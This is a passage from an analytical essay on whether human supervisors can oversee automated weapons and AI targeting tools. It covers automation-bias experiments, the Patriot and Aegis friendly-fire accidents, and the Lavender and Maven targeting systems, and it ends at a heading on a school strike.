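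An operator can spend many hours with a machine that is rarely wrong and still get little practice at correcting it. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if most of the practice consists of watching the machine get things right.

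People can also learn a machine's errors. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors, then continued without it. They kept making the AI's errors, and made no fewer of them over time. If they had only been out of practice, they should have improved as they worked alone. The researchers suggested that participants had learned a new rule from the AI's output. A supervisor who learns the task by watching a machine could likewise learn its systematic errors and then fail to notice them.

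### When deference is reasonable

A supervisor who goes along with a reliable machine may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a supervisor flags 70 per cent of the machine's wrong decisions but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of its right ones. These figures are again invented. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged decision really is wrong. If f is the share of right decisions that the supervisor flags, then:

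share of flags that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When a supervisor reviews 10,000 decisions by the older machine (p = 1/50), they correctly flag 140 errors and needlessly flag 490 right decisions, so about 22 per cent of their flags are correct. With the better machine (p = 1/1,000), they correctly flag 7 errors and needlessly flag about 500 right decisions, so only 1.4 per cent of their flags are correct. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but the better machine makes so few errors that nearly all the flags are false alarms.

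Whether to act on a doubt also depends on how bad each mistake would be. The older machine's supervisor raises 3.5 needless flags for every correct one, so overriding the machine at every flag makes sense only if letting an error through is more than 3.5 times as bad as stopping a right decision. With the better machine, it would have to be about 71 times as bad. In air defence both mistakes can kill. A supervisor who considers them about equally bad should not override either machine on such a flag alone, but wait for stronger evidence.

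A sensible supervisor will therefore raise their criterion when the machine is good, which lowers d, so a drop in d does not by itself prove deskilling or complacency. A supervisor who defers for good reasons still looks at the evidence and will act if it is strong enough, while a complacent one has stopped looking. Both approve nearly everything, so their approval rates do not distinguish them, whether they supervise a weapon or an AI agent. A better test is to present cases with weak and strong signs of error and see whether the supervisor's response changes.

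Deference also goes wrong when it rests on an outdated error rate. If p rises to 1/20, about 42 per cent of the same supervisor's flags are correct, so their doubts deserve much more weight. But the supervisor has to learn that p has changed. If they catch only 30 per cent of errors, they will catch the first one after about 67 decisions on average, and will have missed two or three by then. That may be tolerable in an office, but an air-defence crew may fire far fewer than 67 times in a whole war, and each missed error could mean shooting down an aircraft full of people.

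The overall error rate is also an average, so a machine that errs once in a thousand decisions may err once in twenty when several aircraft fly close together. A supervisor who knows this can defer to the machine in ordinary cases and take their own doubts seriously when aircraft are close together.

Others conclude that the check should come earlier. A former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that people under time pressure fail to take in all the relevant information, so asking them to monitor a weapon until impact risks deadly mistakes. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react. The essay proposes that humans certify in advance that a target is legitimate and that the weapon can identify it better than a person would. Certification removes the need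 for a vigilant supervisor in the conditions that were tested, but it helps less in untested ones, and the essay says engineers can't yet predict when a computer vision system will misidentify something.

### Advice about targets

Several experiments have examined how people respond to a machine's advice about a military target. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and judged whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random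 whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Skill at the task mattered too. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

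These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, whether it was good or bad. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options. Someone who does little better than guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been reasonable. A person who can't do the task has no independent basis for rejecting the machine's answer, which supports Vallor's concern about supervisors who lack expertise.

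Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those trials. When it was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and civilians 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores and background in AI.

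Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so paying attention to them helps cadets only if the descriptions they receive in service are true.

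The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task could also explain the results. They got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Another possible explanation is that the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers' suggestion also conflicts with a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI's failures, and comparing them with cadets who didn't take it, would help to show whether training makes a difference.

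Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers almost every easier round with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

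### Unreliable advice about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference than the aircraft studies did. Before a simulated drone mission, they showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

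In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 American adults online did so in 67 per cent. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. The students' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed. Among the online adults it fell from 65 to 41 per cent. Making the robot less humanlike reduced the reversals only slightly. People were more willing to change an identification from enemy to civilian than the other way round.

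Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and they are right, because the advice was random. It is less clear whether participants should have known better. The robot told them it could make mistakes, but it also said that designers had programmed it to process such images, and nobody told participants whether their answers were right. If two people judge independently and one is more accurate, the less accurate one does best to defer whenever they disagree. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own 2.9, so deferring was consistent with their beliefs.

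The students' only clue to the robot's accuracy was how often it disagreed with them. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would disagree with a typical student in about four trials out of twelve, and this one disagreed in six. Few people could draw a firm conclusion from a difference of two. The experiment therefore shows how readily people assume a machine is competent when they are unsure of themselves and get no feedback. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a machine whose record they knew.

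People may be more sceptical when the advice is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But these are participants' written accounts of their own reasoning, and those in the drone experiments might have said much the same. A target identification that looks technical can also determine who dies without anyone raising a moral question.

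### Who took part, and for how long

Among the experiments on vigilance and target identification, only the West Point study tested members of the armed forces, and they were cadets still in training. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The drone experiments used students and online volunteers. The studies of rare targets included radiologists and airport screeners, whose work resembles a supervisor's in some ways but rarely has to be done within seconds.

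These studies can't show what happens to a supervisor over a year. Only the flight-simulator experiment followed people over several sessions. In it, the disadvantage of constant automation appeared in the second ten-minute block and grew over all four sessions. People who picked up errors from a biased AI kept making them after the AI was gone, but the researchers measured this within the same experiment. The cadets' survey took about 12 minutes.

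The experiments also used machines that were often wrong. The better automation in the flight simulator missed one malfunction in eight, and the advice about aircraft and drone targets was wrong about half the time. Errors rarer than 1 in 100 appear only in the research on visual search, where people had no machine to trust. The claim that a rarely wrong machine is harder to supervise combines findings from different kinds of study, and no single experiment here tests all of it.

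The researchers in the target experiments also scripted the advice themselves and labeled it "AI". A current system might explain its answer or indicate uncertainty, which could help a supervisor spot an error or make a wrong answer more persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to give serving operators a working system that errs perhaps once in a thousand decisions and follow them for months. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of non-commissioned officers and of mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less inclined to defer than cadets.

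## What happened to the crews who supervised Patriot and Aegis?

The volunteers and cadets in the experiments put nobody's life at risk when they wrongly trusted a machine. Accidents with real weapons show what trained crews do when lives are at stake. Between 1988 and 2024, crews of two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, shot down an airliner and three friendly military aircraft, although in each case somebody had the authority to prevent it.

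After any accident, it is hard to tell whether the crew had lost a skill or never had it. They may also have misread a confusing display or control, or received false information that would have misled an expert. In these four cases, there is good evidence of poor training and false information, but almost none that anyone had lost a skill.

### Patriot before 2003

Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. The Army included the mode because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War situations. But Safeguard's designers built it for nuclear war, in which commanders would have tolerated a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Hawley's own early studies supported the view that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary air attack.

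From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which led crews to use automatic mode against Scuds in 1991. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds the crews had stopped. Anecdotal reports also described near misses in which the system misclassified friendly aircraft. But no crew shot one down, and Hawley says the Army came home "very full of itself" and increasingly willing to trust the automatic mode. The near misses were the most useful information the war had produced about that mode, but an army would have overlooked them if it counted only the friendly aircraft it had shot down.

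In 1992 Hawley was working on a project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air-defence school. After reading the research on automation, he told the people who developed Patriot and its training that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using automatic mode as it had in the war. He made the argument in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, but persuaded nobody. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Some later tests produced the same kinds of error that crews would make in 2003, and the Army did not act on those results either.

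After the shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That may be too generous, because the Army Research Laboratory published the paper only in 2005, and people remember warnings that came true better than those that did not. Hawley says only that researchers can predict the kinds of error a system will lead to, but are very poor at predicting when or how often they will happen. The test results gave the Army a stronger reason to act than the paper did, because they showed errors that were already happening.

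### The British Tornado

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's. The rules allowed crews to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

An operator probably approved the shot that brought down the Tornado. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. They presumably mean the Tornado, since the F-18 was shot down in automatic mode. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown.

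The error began when the system mislabelled the aircraft. It is hard to say whether a more expert crew would have doubted the label in time, since the track appeared to be a missile aimed at the crew's own radar. But the Army had given its crews little reason to doubt any label. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, and operators had become biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

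### The US Navy F-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could choose a target but had nothing to fire. Hawley describes how this precaution led to the next shootdown:

1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
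2. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director only wanted the units to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so once a launcher was ready, the system no longer needed anyone's permission.
4. The first available launcher fired.
5. As the missile neared the point where its target should have been, it switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but the seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the missile destroyed it.

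The two shootdowns killed three people.

Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the heat of the moment. Not knowing would suggest poor training or communication, but even an expert can forget under pressure. In both cases the controls made the mistake easy, because an action the director intended only as preparation made the system fire. Commanders had also improvised the arrangement during a war, so nobody can have had much practice with it.

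The launch was not automation bias in the usual sense, because the director had not yet decided to shoot and so had not accepted any advice to do so. Automation bias better explains why nobody aborted the missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry found there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a formal reprimand for the director. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F-18, because they believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. He says they did what the Army had trained them to do.

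Both views could be right, because the evidence may have been available to a crew that had learned not to look for it. But a reprimand addresses carelessness, and it would not have helped the next crew with the same training and launcher controls.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted by forbidding them to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often have too little time to ask for permission during a ballistic missile attack, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction prevented further mistaken shots but would also have stopped most correct ones, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the units.

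### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley writes that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues confirm those two and list a third friendly-fire incident, in which Patriot was the target because somebody mistook a battery for an enemy missile site. The figure of 11 is less certain, because Hawley also writes that the system had classified one of the two aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic missile. The figure may cover all of Patriot's engagements in the war, nine missiles and two aircraft, but Kahn and colleagues give no total to confirm this.

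Even if the count is right, 11 engagements are too few to establish a rate. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The 18 per cent is also the share of shots that went wrong, which is very different from the share of tracks misjudged. Suppose, using invented figures, that Patriot had tracked 10,000 friendly aircraft, mistaken one in 5,000 for a threat, and correctly engaged nine missiles. Two of its 11 shots would then have hit friendly aircraft, although it had judged 99.98 per cent of all tracks correctly. A crew could therefore have found the system right day after day and still have had good reason to question any single decision to fire.

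The three American F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait in March 2026 do not belong in the record of air-defence crews unless the official inquiry finds that such a crew shot them down. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but the Wall Street Journal later reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot the fighters down, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

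### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley concludes that the Army trusted Patriot naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to accept that overseeing an automated weapon is a different job from operating one by hand. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control. In his experience, officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

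The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and gave more weight to the equipment. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found a series of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating procedures that did not suit the mission. This supports the view that a poor interface was partly to blame. Kahn and colleagues agree with Hawley about training, but one of the researchers they quote describes inadequately trained crews in almost the same words as Hawley, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

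Individual Patriot operators in 2003 probably did not lose skills, because they had short training and moved on before they became proficient. Hawley warns that people can lose basic proficiency when a machine does their work, but his example is airline pilots. The Army as an organisation did lose expertise, because its crews had been more experienced in 1991. This fits Hovd's view that deskilling happens mainly in institutions. Automation was at least indirectly responsible if the Army cut expertise because it believed the machine needed less of it, as Hawley's account implies.

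Boredom is a weaker explanation than it first appears. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley takes the "minute of panic" to be the scramble to work out what is going on after hours with little to do. The vigilance experiments were about people who fail to notice a problem, but in the F-18 case the crew noticed an alarm and responded to it. The alarm was false, and a more alert director might have given the same order sooner.

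After the Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003, crews still made the same sort of errors in later tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and they met situations they had not trained for. This is the best support for Hawley's diagnosis, because it suggests that crews had learned to recognise particular past errors without becoming much better at judging new ones. But Hawley gives no figures, and he had long argued for more training, so an independent count of these errors would be stronger evidence.

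### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

US Navy cruisers and destroyers use Aegis to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. Like Patriot, Aegis can identify a track, classify it as a threat and fire unless a human stops the system. The crew can also switch on parts of the automation separately, such as automatic queries to unknown aircraft within a chosen area, or automatic fire only at threats that meet set conditions. This gives the crew some of the intermediate settings that Hawley finds lacking in Patriot.

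Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services used similar machines very differently, with the Army favouring the system's decisions and the Navy favouring those of its sailors. Aboard an Aegis ship, several qualified people work on identifying each track, even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that equipment may malfunction and makes the people on watch responsible.

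Aegis's emphasis on human control did not prevent the worst accident with either system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

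Stress and the expectation of an attack probably explain this better than bad data or deskilling. The information from Aegis was right, and the crew would have done better to believe it. Vincennes was also one of the first ships to have Aegis, so its crew had not spent years leaving the work to it. The interface may have contributed too, by making the correct information hard to find and read quickly under pressure.

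### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

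Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group (the carrier and its escort ships). But it had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group and had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation. The group's joint training had also been rushed. A strike group official quoted by Air Force Times had wanted more than two days of sailing together, so that crews could find out what didn't work and try something else.

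Two systems that help a ship recognise friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. One, Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The other, Link 16, is a data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions. According to The War Zone, the crew did not properly report these failures up the chain of command.

That evening the carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had not helped plan them, and not every unit received the air-defence briefing. Link 16 then went down for about three hours. The Houthis hit back earlier than expected with drones and cruise missiles, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

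The crew lost more information as the jets came back. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was not working properly. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the sailors on duty at the ship's consoles believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty, so they saw the jets only as unknown contacts.

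The captain decided to fire, and the ship launched two missiles within about a minute. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to one retired officer, the battle watch captain represented the admiral commanding the strike group.

That delay did not cause the loss of the jet. Both missiles were in the air within about a minute of the first report, so even an order after two minutes would not have prevented either launch. The danger was that Gettysburg would fire again, since its crew had also targeted a third jet. Investigators did find that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), but the admiral would have had to realise in well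 under a minute that the first shot was a mistake.

### Why nobody on Gettysburg caught the error

Bad data explains much of what happened. How suspicious a contact is when it does not answer an IFF query depends on how well the IFF works. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unknown contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If the IFF gets an answer from 99 per cent of friendly jets, a silent contact has about a 1 per cent chance of being friendly. If a faulty IFF gets an answer from only half of them, the chance is 33 per cent. Watchstanders who did not know about the fault would be almost certain that the contact was a missile, when there was a one in three chance that it was a friendly jet.

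The watchstanders went wrong by deferring to the IFF based on an outdated error rate, though they were not necessarily foolish to trust it, given what they knew. According to Air Force Times, investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working properly, along with distractions on watch.

But faulty equipment does not fully explain the shootdown. According to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, so if the fault alone had been enough to cause a shootdown, there should have been more shootdowns. Gettysburg may have had an unusually bad combination of faults, but its crew had also barely worked with the aircraft it was protecting.

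Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, puts more of the blame on the software. In early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, he argued in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the Navy had delivered the software with serious faults and had not told the ship. Three kinds of message were getting stuck in the computer: IFF replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the electronic-warfare operators, who identify aircraft by their radar emissions. Eyer writes that these faults made the engagement "inevitable".

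Eyer's own account suggests that people could have prevented the shootdown. One operator on Gettysburg had received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. An electronic-warfare operator also recognised the jet and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck. Someone aboard the carrier said on the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act. These details come from unnamed sources, but they fit the Navy's finding, quoted by Task & Purpose, that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

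Eyer also describes a safeguard that may have made matters worse. Before any missile launch, the system automatically sends an IFF query, and it will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid friendly reply. If the replies get stuck, the safeguard fails without any visible sign. A crew that relied on it could then have taken the system's failure to block the launch as further evidence that the target was hostile.

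The people who knew that the jet was friendly were competent enough to tell that the decision was wrong, but they did not get the captain to listen. The Navy calls intervening to make a captain listen "forceful backup". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of it among the causes, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion in the group. The captain had lost track of the situation, and investigators found that the sailors around him were unable to help him regain it.

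It is less clear whether the watchstanders had lost the skill or never had it. Investigators wrote that they failed to apply forceful backup "as expected, trained on, and certified", so the Navy had at least tried to teach it. They may have lost some of it during the weeks away from the group, failed to use it under stress, or passed the certification without learning much. Investigators also found their proficiency deficient, but no one can tell how much of this was decline without an earlier test of the same people.

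Eyer does describe a decline across the Navy. Sailors used to attend long courses that taught them to repair their systems, he says, but now they swap parts until something works or ask for help from shore. This may be a loss of expertise about the machine, and could make operators slower to recognise a fault. But he says the Navy cut the courses because they were expensive. Modern "black box" equipment made the cut possible, much as Patriot's automation may have made it seem safe to train crews less.

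### Does Gettysburg weaken the contrast between the services?

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, a month before Gettysburg fired on the jets, so the shootdown is a test of it. If the Navy's habits keep its crews from trusting machines too much, its accidents should resemble that of the Vincennes, where people disbelieved correct information. The Gettysburg accident looks more like the Patriot accidents. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the captain most, but also faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

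The contrast is therefore a weaker guide to the kinds of error each service makes. The two cases still differ in that Gettysburg's captain chose to fire, whereas a Patriot launcher fired at the F-18 without anyone intending it. But that difference doesn't hold for the Tornado case if an operator approved the shot.

The Navy's approach depends on several well-practised people checking each identification and speaking up, so it works only as well as the Navy trains its crews. One could defend the approach by saying that Gettysburg did not follow it, because this crew lacked the practice. Eyer says that the ship's pre-deployment training results would have counted as a failure in the 2000s, but that the Navy certified it anyway because it has too few cruisers. If he is right, the Navy in 2024 had come to resemble the Army in 2003, with crews that were qualified only on paper. Much of the unclassified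 evidence for the Navy's scepticism about machines is also old, since the manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991.

The Navy's record in the Red Sea may still be better than Patriot's in 2003. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation, while Patriot hit two friendly aircraft in a war with about 11 engagements. But the Navy figure counts attempted attacks rather than engagements, and ballistic missiles leave less time to think than drones do. The number of friendly aircraft nearby also matters, as the invented Patriot figures showed. Nobody has compared the two services' error rates while accounting for these differences.

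The 1991 manual warns that the IFF may be malfunctioning and advises getting as many air units as possible to check the contact. But it adds that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a fault in the ship's own equipment can make a friendly aircraft a target, even if the crew suspects the fault. Eyer says that on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown the ships' task was likewise to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly.

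## Do people who approve machine-recommended targets stay morally engaged?

The Patriot and Aegis crews had little time to act, and most of them thought a missile was coming. Officers who approve targets for air strikes usually have more time, because their own side chooses when to attack. In the recent wars in Gaza and Iran, some of these officers worked with targets that software had proposed. A person has to approve each strike and can often ask for more information or refuse, so these cases are a useful test of moral engagement even though the software is not an autonomous weapon.

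There is some evidence that people stop questioning targets and refusing to approve them, but it comes mostly from a few anonymous accounts and press reports about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The most detailed evidence comes from Israeli officers who described approving targets in about 20 seconds each, and whose army had not required them to check much more.

### What an observer could measure

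Moral engagement is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what people do. The easiest behavior to record is how long an officer spends on each target. An officer can't read an intelligence file in twenty seconds, but a longer review doesn't prove moral engagement, because the officer may have spent an hour choosing the right bomb.

The questions that staff ask are more revealing, especially those that the recommendation doesn't answer, such as who else lives in the house or how old the satellite picture is. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes two such questions in British targeting doctrine. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still alienate a local community that the force depends on for intelligence. If the staff discussed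 whether they should strike, at least one person treated the decision as still open.

Reviewers' refusals are informative only if the observer knows roughly how often the machine is wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of a program's targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors should refuse at least 50 targets in every 1,000. If they refuse only two, they are either not checking or unable to tell good targets from bad ones.

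A researcher could also ask officers afterwards whom they had expected to find at the target. An officer who can't say was paying little attention to who might be harmed. Later distress is a weaker sign of moral engagement, because a careful officer may feel little after a justified strike, while another may have nightmares about a strike they never questioned.

### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants and possible targets for assassination. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, revealed how it worked. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that people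 often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that these errors contributed to the high number of civilian deaths. Checking that a target is male catches an error only when the target is a woman. If Lavender mistook a male shopkeeper for a militant with the same name, the officer would approve the strike.

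The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the computer's data is only advisory and humans still make the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also told the Guardian in April 2024 that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The first reply is compatible with what the sources said, because an officer who glances at a name for 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The second contradicts them, though the sources were describing what analysts did rather than what their directives required. Records of how long each review took and how many targets officers refused would largely settle the dispute.

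An error rate of 10 per cent is far too high to justify the deference that makes sense with a very accurate machine. If an officer knows nothing about a target except that Lavender is right nine times in ten, approving is better than refusing only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as letting a real militant go. Many people would reject that trade-off, and it leaves out the relatives and neighbours who would die in the same bombing. Whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough to review a target had in effect accepted the trade-off for every name on the list.

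The officers' checks may have become less thorough over time. According to Common Dreams, a source whom the magazine calls B. said that a person had to verify the target for only a few seconds, but also that "at first, we did checks". Checks would decline in this way if people gradually stopped treating a machine's decisions as their own. But the army's sweeping approval had also made thorough checks unnecessary, and its policy on civilian casualties was permissive, so the officers may have been obeying orders rather than losing interest.

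At least some of the people who approved targets in seconds seem to have cared about the result, if only afterwards. If they had been indifferent, they would have had little reason to tell a journalist what they had done. But those who spoke may have been unusually troubled, so their accounts don't show how their colleagues felt or how typical the 20 seconds was.

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

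The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on a digital map. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. The people the software was meant to help were already making many mistakes. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, gives an example from that time of five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot.

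Maven can now suggest targets, rank them and help staff choose weapons, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. The system also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Manson says these models speed up the process but don't find targets in images.

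American forces used Maven in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody has published how many people reviewed those targets, so we don't know how long each review took. One reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds per target, while 42 working at the same time would have had about an hour. At the 20 seconds per target that +972's source described, one person could have approved all 1,000 in under six hours.

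Some of the review took place before the war. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Maven may not have proposed all of the first day's targets. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day.

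Maven's increased capacity is a better reason for concern. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. If an army used all the extra capacity without adding reviewers, they would have a fifth as much time for each target. The US military says commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says the process leading to those decisions is moving so fast that the ability to check them is declining.

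Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on the screen, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. His story resembles B.'s, and it includes no order to check less. But he is one person, and accepting a possible target comes before authorising a strike. Still, if everyone later in the process assumes that he has looked carefully, his decision to accept a target matters almost as much as the commander's decision to authorise the strike.

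### The school in Minab

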